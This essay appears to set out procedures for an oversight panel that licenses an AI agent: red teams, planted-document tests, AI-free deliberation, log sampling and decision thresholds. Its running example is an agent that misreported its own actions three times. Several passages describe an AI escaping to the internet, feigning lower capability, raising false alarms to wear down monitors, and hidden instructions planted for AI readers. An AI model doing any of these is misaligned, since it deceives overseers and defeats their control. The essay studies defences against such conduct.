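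A red team can therefore be as biased as the people it challenges, and it can be a controlled channel. If a rival developer secretly pays a member of the team, the panel will hear a strong case for refusal and think it independent. Red-team members should file the same disclosure form as witnesses, and nobody who has campaigned for or against the system should choose them. They should also work on a question that evidence can settle, such as "Does the agent report its own violations honestly?" Asking "Can we trust this developer?" would invite a polemic like Pipes's.

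### What the experiments support

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways for small groups of business students to make recommendations about a company. In some groups, members acted as devil's advocates and criticised their colleagues' plan. In others, they drew up a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the case until they agreed. Both adversarial methods produced better recommendations than consensus did. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to keep working together.

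Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of an appointed devil's advocate, including one who actually held the view he argued for. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the advocates. In a related experiment, people who heard an appointed advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

These results are compatible, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and worse than one who really disagrees. They may also help explain the Israeli officer's failure. He seems to have believed his warnings, but his colleagues knew it was his job to disagree. Still, the experiments involved low stakes and short discussions, and none tested whether a critic can expose forged evidence.

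The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* recommends another approach, which is to train all analysts in structured techniques instead of relying on "lone designated contrarians". The best-known technique is Richards Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst makes a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

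Researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts in a trial published in 2018. They randomly assigned 25 to learn and use the technique and let the others work as they pleased. Each analyst read 12 facts about a detained man and estimated the chance that he belonged to each of four tribes. The researchers compared these estimates with the correct probabilities.

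| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of each fact's usefulness and its true usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have been wrong by 33 points on average. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but they give no sign that ACH helped. The technique made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this didn't improve their estimates. Simple arithmetic worked better, and the error fell by 61% when the researchers rescaled each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across all 50 analysts.

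A 2019 analysis of the same analysts' written work suggests why the groups were so similar. Most of those told to use ACH didn't follow its rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation, while 80% of the others made a similar table without being told to. The researchers told everyone to assume that the detainee was truthful, so the trial didn't test whether ACH helps against deception. Such a table may help a panel organise evidence, but the panel shouldn't accept a completed table as proof that someone has challenged the decision.

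The evidence favours looking for a sincere dissenter first. Before the panel of seven discusses its draft decision, a clerk can privately ask each member and staff expert whether they think it is wrong. If someone does, that person should lead the challenge, with an assistant and two weeks to prepare. If nobody does, and the decision meets one of the three conditions in the 1975 proposal, the panel can appoint an outsider. She should be free to conclude that the draft is right, and should state how likely she thinks it is to be wrong. The chair should expect some resentment, given how the students felt about arguing, and make clear that the panel asked for the criticism.

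### Planting false papers

A challenger can argue well and still lose because someone has altered the documents she relies on. A red team can find out whether staff would notice such changes by running a seeded test, in which it alters some documents itself.

Airports have long tested their screeners in a similar way. Software on some X-ray machines occasionally adds the image of a weapon to a scan of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals the test. Undercover testers also try to carry mock weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners had failed to stop the testers in 67 of 70 tests.

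In papers for the panel of seven, the red team could change "3%" to "0.3%", delete a warning about a doubtful log, or attribute the developer's comparison to the evaluator. It could also hide an instruction to an AI summariser in an annex. The altered papers should arrive by the usual routes, mixed with genuine ones. People who didn't design the checks should make some of the alterations, because designers tend to test for tricks they have already thought of.

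Suppose staff catch 12 of 20 altered briefings. Their catch rate is 60%, but 20 tests leave a wide margin of error.

| Result | Catch rate in the tests | Plausible true rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 70 | 4% | 1% to 12% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | At least 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | At least 95% |

Staff who miss about 14% of altered papers would still catch all 20 in a set of 20 tests about 5% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. A small number of tests can show that a check is very bad, as at the airports, but can't show that it is very good. Small samples also make progress hard to measure. If staff are tested 20 times a year and their true catch rate stays at 70%, the number of catches will differ by four or more between two years over a fifth of the time.

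The catch rate also affects how much the panel should trust its papers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has altered the evaluator's report on its way to members so that it says "safe". If staff catch 60% of such alterations and never reject an honest report, a "safe" report that passes their check has a likelihood ratio of about 5.3, compared with 3.4 without the check. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the ratio could be from 4.3 to 6.8. It will be lower if a real opponent makes subtler changes than the red team. The test also doesn't cover an evaluator who wrote what the developer wanted in the first place, so the panel needs back-checks as well.

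Staff could catch every altered paper by objecting to every paper they see, so the red team should count false alarms too. If staff catch 60% of altered papers but also flag 10% of genuine ones, and a real opponent has altered 1 paper in 100, only about 6% of their flags will be correct. The panel may not have the resources to investigate the rest.

Members and staff should agree in advance that tests will happen during the year, without knowing when. Evaluators should agree in their contracts, since an altered report attributes false statements to them. The developer should also know that the body runs such tests. Results should describe stages of the process, such as "the summary check", and no one should lose a bonus over them, because people who fear the tests will help one another pass. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that a screening company at San Francisco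 airport had tracked undercover testers on security cameras in 2003 and 2004 and warned its screeners.

Before each test, the red team gives sealed copies of the original and altered papers to someone outside the staff, such as the body's lawyer. It includes a record of who approved the test, who will receive the altered paper and when that paper must be withdrawn. If staff then find an alteration that isn't in these records, they know it isn't part of a test. The records also prevent a forger who is caught from claiming to have been running a test.

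The red team's false papers must never influence a vote, so the panel can't vote while any test remains open. The red team should withdraw each false paper within two days, tell everyone who opened it exactly what was false, and give them the original. Two people then search emails, meeting notes and any files stored in AI tools for copies, and sign the record when they finish.

Even this may not be enough, because people often keep relying on a false claim after hearing it corrected. Most tests should therefore target the staff's checks, before papers reach members. To test the members, the red team can use a closed case or an invented one.

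### Powers that last

A red team needs access to raw material, a separate reporting line, the right to a written reply, and the right to force a delay. Any of these powers can remain on paper long after it has stopped working.

Access means that the team can open the agent's logs and the evaluator's worksheets without asking the staff whose work it is checking, and it should also be able to speak to the people who produced them. Ipcha Mistabra had access to the raw intelligence, but a handful of people can't read much of it, and machines are a doubtful substitute. Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how Israel handled the captured invasion plan, said he was shocked to find that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts, according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*. A red team that reads only AI summaries has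 likewise lost its access. To check for this, the chair can ask for one finding each quarter that the team could have made only from the original records.

The red team should report to the whole panel, not through the staff director. Amit Saar, who led research in Israeli military intelligence, claimed that he had drafted an urgent letter warning that Israel's enemies saw an opportunity to attack. He first sought permission from the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence. An oversight body should let its red team write to members without anyone's approval, and should fix the team's budget and terms of office in advance. A separate reporting line becomes useless if the body gradually fills the team with junior people whom members don't take seriously, as happened to Israel's unit. Members should therefore watch who joins the team and what happens to their careers afterwards.

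In October 2026 the Israeli army gave V a certificate of appreciation, and its chief of staff condemned "the suppression of critical thinking" (JNS, 2026, *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military*). Less than two months earlier, an unofficial watchdog had claimed the army was again silencing the soldiers who watch the Gaza border (Busheri, 2026, *IDF silencing female observers again on Gaza threat, watchdog warns*). If the claim is true, public praise for a past dissenter has done little to protect current ones.

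Written replies make it harder to ignore an objection. The red team numbers its objections, and a named panel member answers each one before the vote. Staff shouldn't write the answers. In *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025), Hanan Shai, a retired Israeli colonel, argues similarly that the commander, not the intelligence service, is responsible for explaining the situation.

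Suppose the team objects that the briefing omits three false accounts. The member can accept the objection and correct the briefing, or reject it, give her reasons and say what evidence would change her mind. Replying only that "the panel has noted this concern" does not count as an answer. The team then marks whether she has dealt with the objection, and the exchange stays attached to the decision.

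The red team's power to require answers can weaken when members copy old replies, or when the team submits many trivial objections to look thorough. A limit of five objections per decision would help with both problems. Members can also accept an objection and then do nothing. GAO reported in 2019 that covert testers at the US Transportation Security Administration had referred nine security weaknesses for repair, and that the agency had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018. Each accepted objection therefore needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it.

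The right to force a delay matters because a challenge can come too late. Saar planned to send his letter after the Jewish holiday of Simchat Torah, but Hamas attacked that day. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Aryeh Amidror, had also arranged a discussion to challenge the army's assumptions about Hamas. He scheduled it for after the holidays and did not invite the signals-intelligence officer who had warned about the exercises, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*. While fighting his dismissal, Amidror cited the discussion as evidence that he had taken the danger seriously.

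An oversight body can usually postpone its vote, whereas Israel's leaders could not postpone an attack. The red team could have the right to delay a decision once, by up to 14 days, if it names a test whose result might change the outcome. For example, it might ask the panel's engineer to run another 200 tasks, which would have about a 78% chance of exposing at least one false account if these occur at the same rate as in the evaluator's tests. During the delay, the developer may do with the agent only what the default rule allows, meaning the decision that applies when the evidence isn't good enough.

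If the red team delays every vote, developers will apply two weeks earlier and members will stop asking what the delay is for. A team that never delays a vote may be afraid to use its power to do so. Each year the chair should compare the votes the team delayed with the objections that later proved correct, and ask the team privately whether anyone discouraged it from delaying a vote.

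## Deliberating without AI

Once the red team has its answers, the members still have to decide, and many people now make decisions with an AI assistant open. AI-free deliberation is a stage of decision-making in which members read, argue and vote without AI tools or AI-written text.

Deliberating without AI protects how members form and exchange their judgments. Suppose each of the panel's seven members, thinking alone, has a 20% chance of asking for the worksheet that contains the three false accounts. The chance that at least one of them asks is then 79%. If all seven rely on the same assistant, and it has a 20% chance of mentioning the worksheet, the panel's chance is only about 20%. Real members are less independent than this because they have read the same briefing, but having seven of them helps only if they can notice different things.

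Keeping AI out of the room doesn't make the papers that members bring into it more reliable. If an evaluator's "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 when members receive it, the ratio is still 3.4 after they hand in their phones. Excluding AI also can't undo the effect of a conversation a member had with a chatbot last week.

### Juries, cardinals and secure rooms

American judges can sequester a jury, which means the jurors live in a hotel during the trial while court officers screen their news and calls. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial lived this way for about nine months. Judges rarely order it because it is expensive and miserable for jurors, so most jurors go home at night with instructions not to discuss the case or look anything up. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since 2015 for jurors to research their case during the trial, with a maximum sentence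 of two years. Judges there can also order jurors to hand over their phones. The offence covers deliberately seeking information relevant to the case, so it would presumably cover asking a chatbot about it.

Cardinals electing a pope follow stricter rules, which John Paul II issued in 1996. They may not communicate with outsiders except in grave and urgent cases, and they may not follow the news. They can't bring in devices that record or transmit, and technicians search the Sistine Chapel for hidden ones. In May 2025 the Vatican also switched off the mobile phone transmitters on its territory. But by then the cardinals had spent about two weeks in preparatory meetings, when they could still read press coverage of the candidates, so anyone hoping to influence them would have done it during those weeks.

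US officials read highly classified papers in a secure room called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). They leave phones, laptops and smartwatches outside, and the papers stay inside. Leaving devices outside is meant to protect secrets, but it can also keep AI out of the room. The rule depends on people following it. In October 2019 about two dozen members of Congress, some carrying phones, walked into a SCIF to protest against a closed impeachment hearing and delayed a witness by about five hours. A clerk can't do much about a panel member who does this, so the chair needs the power to suspend the meeting.

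### Recent bans on AI

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, forbade the state's district judges to use AI tools to reach findings or judgments. Judges may use approved tools for other work, but courts must record each use, and anyone who breaks the rules can face disciplinary action. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has barred grant reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques, largely because uploading an application would breach confidentiality.

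Keeping AI out of meetings is harder. In 2025 European Commission officials told participants in an online meeting that they could not bring AI agents. A host can remove a note-taking program that joins the call as a visible participant, but can't see software running on someone's own computer.

In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, looked for reviewers who had broken an agreement to use no AI. They hid instructions in the papers so that a language model reading one would put particular phrases into the review. They caught around 500 reviewers and rejected nearly 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted. The test catches only people who give the whole file to a model and don't notice the phrases, so it misses someone who asks a chatbot about the paper in her own words. An oversight body could use the same test in papers that members read at home, if they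 agree to such tests in advance. During the meeting, it is simpler to use paper and have a clerk watch the room.

### What happens to people who write with AI

Even if a member uses an AI assistant only to draft her notes, it may still influence her opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar situation. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly set it to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. An assistant that argued against social media moved opinion almost as far the other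 way.

Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Laziness doesn't explain the assistant's influence very well, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. People who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards its view in their writing, though less than those who hurried.

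Jakesch and colleagues hadn't measured people's opinions before the experiment. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, did so in a 2026 follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In one of its two experiments, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the views of those who used a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not. In the other experiment, with 1,485 people, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and it appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

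People who only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing changed their views less than people who had the assistant while they wrote. A body that can't remove AI from all its work should therefore remove it first from what members write themselves. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after the task, made no difference, so a member who says she knows the assistant is biased and will allow for it probably won't allow enough.

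*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people writing with an opinionated assistant spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more on judging the ideas on the screen, yet still feel in control. A panel member who begins with an assistant's list of issues might judge every item sensibly without thinking of an issue the list omits.

In these experiments, researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and participants wrote short pieces with nothing at stake. The follow-up measured only short-term effects. On a panel of seven, a ten-point shift would amount to less than one vote, so it would matter mainly when the panel was closely divided.

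Writing down an opinion before hearing from an AI only partly protects it from the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. Members may hold on to a reasoned judgment more firmly than an impression of faces, but they should still avoid AI between their first judgment and the vote.

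Relying on AI may also leave people less able to work without it. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which about ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading made people perform worse once the help was gone, though it notes that the wider evidence is not yet fully established. Experts show signs of the same problem. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Patients were not assigned at random, so some other change during that time may explain the drop. Still, members who use AI all year may be out of practice when they deliberate without it, so it would be sensible to have them rehearse on a closed case.

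### The case for letting AI in

Chwalisz and colleagues write for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. They ask whether an AI tool leaves people more or less able to deliberate once it is taken away, and they don't want to ban AI from deliberation. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus, for example, can still do it without one. By this test, transcription and translation take away almost none of participants' ability to deliberate. A first-draft summary deprives them of some practice but may be worth it if they go on to question and revise it. Having AI make sense of the discussion defeats the purpose, because doing that together is much of what deliberation is. Facilitators told the institute that energy leaves the room when AI takes over this work, but they have an interest in facilitation, and nobody has measured the effect.

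An oversight body also has to ask who could control an AI tool, because the answer can make an otherwise low-risk use unsafe. Transcription is one such use if the software can send a private discussion to the developer or drop the word "not" from the minutes, so a clerk should take notes by hand.

The best-known evidence in favour of AI comes from Tessler and colleagues (2024), who built a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants submit their opinions, one language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts which draft the members will endorse most. The members criticise that draft and the system revises it. More than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups became less polarised. The AI's statements also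 included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

That is an advantage for a group trying to find common ground, though 56% is not a large margin. An oversight panel has to judge the agent correctly, and its members can all endorse a statement that is wrong. Suppose six members think the agent is reliable and one is worried about the three false accounts. All seven might sign a sentence that "welcomes the agent's strong record and notes the importance of accurate reporting". That sentence would win more support than one saying that the agent lied three times, but it would be less useful.

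Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of an AI-drafted statement to the contributions behind it, letting participants challenge clauses, and giving people the final say and a veto. One way to check a link is to remove the contribution, generate the statement again, and see whether the clause changes. The design still needs testing. It could help a panel discover that a draft didn't reflect a dissenting member's views, but only if someone outside the developer's control ran the check.

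AI also lets a small staff handle much more material. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. But Weinberg warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and exaggerate agreement, and that public institutions seldom have the staff to audit them.

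A stronger argument concerns speed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that reviewing an autonomous system's work afterwards is too late to control the risk. Supervisors need to watch it as it operates and be able to suspend it, which they call "only really possible through automation". They point out that a review for Britain's financial regulator recommended an AI-enabled system of supervision. (Microsoft funded their research, though they take responsibility for its views.)

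Supervising an agent probably requires AI, since no panel of seven can watch thousands of actions an hour. But the panel can decide without AI whether to license the agent, what it may do, what should trigger an automatic stop and who may restart it. Software can then enforce those limits, and its records can become evidence at the next review. Since similar models share errors, an AI supervisor may miss the agent's mistakes, so the panel also needs people to do some of the checks.

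### Running an AI-free decision

The procedure takes time, so the body should reserve it for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Its rules could require an AI-free stage for any first deployment, any proposal to lift a restriction, and any case in which the developer's models helped prepare the evidence. The body should set these rules in advance, or the chair may find a reason to skip the stage when a deadline is close. Emergency stops shouldn't wait for this stage. An official can suspend the agent at once, and members can review the suspension later.

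The vetter prepares the papers from the original logs, the evaluator's worksheets and the engineer's notes on the shutdown drill, all of which come directly to the panel. She writes the briefing on an offline computer with predictive text turned off, and puts the page number of the original beside each claim. Members need to see the agent's own accounts of its actions as evidence, even though they are also AI-written text, so she prints them word for word next to the log of what the agent did.

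From the day the papers go out, members use no AI for anything connected with the case. They tell the clerk about any earlier use. The clerk can't reverse the effects of that use, but the panel should know if five of its seven members have already discussed the agent with the developer's chatbot.

Before any discussion, each member spends an hour writing a private judgment by hand. She records her provisional vote, how likely she thinks it is that the agent reports its actions honestly, her main reasons, and what would change her mind. She seals the judgment and gives it to the clerk, who opens all seven together and reads them aloud without names. If all seven rely on the same sentence in the briefing, the panel checks that sentence first. The member with the most unusual judgment can then choose to speak first, before the others have talked one another into agreement.

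Members will have factual questions, such as whether the agent could delete its own log. A jury with a question sends the judge a note, and the judge normally shows it to the lawyers on both sides and answers in open court. The panel can do much the same. A member writes the question on a numbered slip, the clerk takes it to a staff member outside, and a written answer comes back for everyone. The answer includes who found the information, which page of which original document it came from, and whether anyone used AI to look for it. If the staff have to ask the developer, they should request a whole file instead of one page, because a precise request would reveal what worries the panel.

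English courts normally don't let a jury hear new evidence after it has retired to consider its verdict. An oversight panel can be more flexible, but it should record any important new fact in the provenance register and give the developer a chance to reply before the vote.

Members go home overnight under the same instructions as ordinary jurors, and the panel has to trust them to follow these. They vote the next morning. Everyone fills in a signed paper ballot at the same time, so nobody can wait to see how the chair votes. One member then drafts the reasons for the decision, and the others correct the draft by hand.

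The clerk keeps the papers, the private judgments, the slips and answers, the ballots and a note of any breach. These records let a later reviewer see who changed their mind and what came before the change. Staff may use software to translate or format the published decision, but someone has to compare the result with the signed original.

Members leave their phones, watches and smart glasses in lockers. A member who needs a screen reader, live captions or a hearing aid with built-in AI must still be able to take part, so the body should supply an equivalent that works offline and have its engineer check it. If a member admits breaking the rules, the panel can collect new private judgments and carry on, but a member who hides a breach should lose her vote on that case.

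### Reading 4,000 pages

The strongest practical objection is the amount of reading. If each of the 400 test tasks produced ten pages of logs, the panel has 4,000 pages to read. At 30 pages an hour, that takes about 133 hours. Dividing the pages among five readers reduces this to about 27 hours each, but then only one person will have seen each page.

Reading a random 20% cuts this to about five hours each. The staff should choose whole tasks at random rather than single pages. To spot a false account, a reader has to compare the page that shows what the agent did with the page that gives the agent's own account, and a random 20% of pages will include both only 4% of the time.

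| Share read | Hours for each of five readers | Chance of missing all 3 false accounts, choosing single pages | Chance of missing all 3, choosing whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 13 | 42% | 12% |
| 20% | 5 | 88% | 51% |
| 7.5% | 2 | 98% | 79% |

These figures assume that readers recognise a false account when they have both pages in front of them, which gets less likely after several hours of reading. Like back-checks, random reading is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If the agent had misreported its actions in 20 tasks, reading 80 whole tasks would expose at least one of them about 99% of the time.

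Under the back-checker's method, readers check all 12 out-of-scope tasks and a random 20% of the rest. That is about 900 pages here, or six hours for each reader. The method will find all three false accounts if the evaluator's list is complete. Staff should draw the random tasks only after the logs arrive, using dice or a printed table of random numbers, so that nobody can know beforehand which tasks the readers will check.

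### Three arrangements compared

The problem is harder if the evaluator has left the three tasks off its list, because nobody knows where to look. AI could help here. Suppose a language model searches all the logs and picks 20 suspicious tasks, with a 70% chance of including each of the three. Staff read those 20 and a random 80. If nobody controls the model, the chance of missing all three falls from 51% to about 1%. If someone does control it and has made it skip all three, the chance stays at 51%, because staff still read the random 80. If there is a 20% chance that someone controls the model, the overall chance of missing all three is about 11%.

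The panel can benefit from a search tool it doesn't fully trust, as long as the tool can only add to what people read. The model should give the vetter only a list of task numbers, because its descriptions of the tasks might influence her. The limit of 20 prevents a hostile model from overwhelming the readers with harmless tasks.

The oversight body can also have two panels decide the same case, one with AI and one without, and then examine where they differ. The table compares the options, assuming that seven members meet for two eight-hour days and that parallel panels read separate random samples.

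| Arrangement | Hours of work per decision | Chance of missing all 3 false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage, staff read everything | 245 | Close to 0% |
| No AI at any stage, staff read 20% | 139 | 51% |
| AI picks extra tasks to read, members deliberate without it | 145 | 11% |
| Parallel panels, one with AI and one without | 284 | 6% |

The 70% figure is invented, and a real model might do much better or worse. Even so, using AI only for preparation looks like the best choice for most bodies. It adds about six hours of reading to the arrangement that takes the fewest hours, and it keeps AI out of the stage at which it changed people's minds in the co-writing experiments. A panel that makes six such decisions a year would need about 870 hours, or about half of one person's working year. If a mistake could kill people, reading everything may be worth another 100 hours.

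Parallel panels, one using AI and one working without it, are most useful for finding out how AI affects a body's decisions. Each panel lists the facts it relied on, with page numbers, before it learns the other's verdict. Someone who sat on neither panel then checks any fact that appears on only one list. The AI-assisted panel may have found a false account on a page that nobody on the other panel read. The AI-free panel may have noticed that "follows instructions reliably" came from a summary and not from the logs. If the panels still disagree, the AI-free panel's vote should count, and the other panel's reasons should stay on the record. Agreement doesn't show that the logs are genuine, because a falsified log would mislead both panels.

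A single disagreement doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the AI. If each panel independently reaches the right decision 85% of the time, they will disagree in about a quarter of cases through honest error. Repeated disagreement in the same direction is stronger evidence. If the panels disagree six times and the AI-assisted panel is the one that wants to approve each time, chance alone would produce that result only 1.6% of the time. At six decisions a year, collecting six disagreements would take about four years, but a body could get an earlier answer by running the comparison on closed cases.

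## Deciding on doubtful information and recovering from a compromised source

Even after careful deliberation, members have to vote on evidence that someone may have tampered with. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose the panel of seven has refused to let the company deploy its AI agent because of the three false accounts. The company paused training the agent's successor, changed its methods, and now asks the panel for permission to resume.

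AI companies usually make this decision themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October but OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October. Earlier in the year, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

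### From the file to the vote

The panel's staff find that the claim of a fixed fault comes from the company's own tests, and they mark it "doubtful" in the register. A disclosure form shows that one witness used the company's model to write his summary, so staff remove it. The panel picks an evaluator by lot and pays it from the company's deposit. The evaluator reports "safe", and a back-checker agrees with its scoring. A university laboratory with no ties to any developer runs separate tests and also reports "safe". Six thousand public comments support the company but contain no new facts, so staff ignore the number of comments.

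The red team then objects that the same company engineer delivered the model to both the evaluator and the laboratory, and could have given them a better-behaved version than the one in training. The member assigned to reply can't rule this out, and puts the chance at 5%. The members hand in their phones and vote the next morning.

They had agreed beforehand that a wrong approval would be 20 times worse than a wrong refusal. If *p* is the chance that it is safe to resume, the expected loss from approving is 20 × (1 − *p*), and the expected loss from refusing is *p*. Approving is better only when the odds of safety, *p* / (1 − *p*), are above 20 to 1, which means *p* is above about 95.2%.

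Before reading either report, members put the chance of safety at 70%, or odds of 2.3 to 1. They then multiply those odds by each report's likelihood ratio. The table uses the same error rates as before and a 20% chance of control for each source, except in the first row.

| Evidence, all saying "safe" | Odds of safety | Chance of safety | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fully trusted report | 22 to 1 | 95.7% | Approve |
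| One report that someone may control | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | Refuse |
| Two reports that the same party may control | 10 to 1 | 91.2% | Refuse |
| Two reports with separate risks of control | 27 to 1 | 96.5% | Approve |
| The same two, with a 5% chance of a hidden shared controller | 17 to 1 | 94.5% | Refuse |

The last row describes the panel's case, so it refuses.

### A verdict that depends on a guess

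The panel would have approved if the member had put the chance of a hidden shared controller at 3%, but would still have refused at 4%. Nobody can measure such a probability to within one percentage point. To be 95% confident that the probability was low enough for approval, the panel would need to have investigated more than 90 past pairs of sources and found no shared controller in any of them. At six decisions a year, collecting that many would take over 15 years, and the investigators might still miss a well-hidden controller.

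Other inputs matter almost as much. The panel would have approved if members had started at 73% instead of 70%, or had counted a wrong approval as 17 times worse instead of 20. A member who wants a particular verdict could reach it by adjusting any of these numbers slightly and calling the change a matter of judgment.

The panel can make this harder by fixing the ratio between the harm of a wrong approval and the harm of a wrong refusal before the company applies. The ratio is a judgment about values, so a legislature or the full panel should set it, not the staff who prepare the case. The estimates of control that members write down before opening a report also help. If a member finds 1% and 9% equally plausible as the chance of a shared controller, she should use the average, 5%. Being unsure of a probability isn't itself a reason to refuse.

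It also helps to work out the break-even point, because members will find it easier to discuss whether the chance is above or below 3% than to choose a number from nothing. If reasonable members disagree about that, the panel should look for evidence that makes the answer matter less.

In this case, the panel's engineer could collect the model herself and do the manual check described earlier, which passes 40% of unsafe systems. If she reports "safe", the odds rise from 17 to 1 to 38 to 1, and the panel could approve even if the chance that the first two sources share a controller were as high as 17%. If she reports "unsafe", the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1 and the panel refuses. Although this check is fairly weak, it would help the panel more than months of argument about the 5%, provided that the hidden controller can't influence her too. Another report from a source that the same party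 might steer would be far less useful, because of the 1/*c* limit.

### Choosing a default

Members can use the 20-to-1 threshold to decide how to vote on the evidence they have, but they also need a default rule for when the evidence is late, missing or too doubtful to use. Everyone involved will know the rule and can plan around it.

| Default | Whom it favours | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
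| Refuse until shown safe | People who would suffer from a mistake, and rivals already in the market | A rival raises false alarms so that the case never closes |
| Approve until shown unsafe | The developer | The developer withholds logs, disputes every evaluator and keeps operating in the meantime |
| Approve for a limited time | Developers whose systems someone can reliably stop | The developer behaves well until renewal, or makes the system too useful to switch off |

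False alarms can be very effective under the first rule. Suppose the panel has reached 27 to 1 and is about to approve. A rival then arranges for another tester to report "unsafe". If members trust this report fully, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. Even if they think there is a 20% chance that a rival controls the tester, the odds fall to 7 to 1 and the panel refuses. An alarm should therefore lead to a short delay and a specific test, as a red team's objection does, and the tester that raised it should have to hand over its worksheets.

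Under the second rule, the developer gains from every week the panel waits, so the panel can set a date after which it treats missing logs as evidence against the developer. It should make an exception when someone else caused the delay. Otherwise, a rival could hold up the logs to get the developer's system suspended.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of the first kind for some internal alerts. When the company's monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which makes sense when a pause does little harm. But an AI agent that learned to trigger false alarms could interrupt staff so often that they grew tired and began to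 dismiss the alerts.

California's proposed emergency power is closer to the second rule. Officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. This is a sensible way to handle visible emergencies, but it offers less protection against a developer who controls the evidence, because compelling evidence may never reach officials.

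Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block the training of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards don't match those levels, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That would combine the first two rules, with refusal as the default only for the most capable systems. It would also give developers a reason to make a model look less capable in tests.

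Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and will wait longer if it judges its safeguards inadequate by then, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Importantly, reaching the date doesn't automatically permit the company to start, but Anthropic still decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

### When a limited approval makes sense

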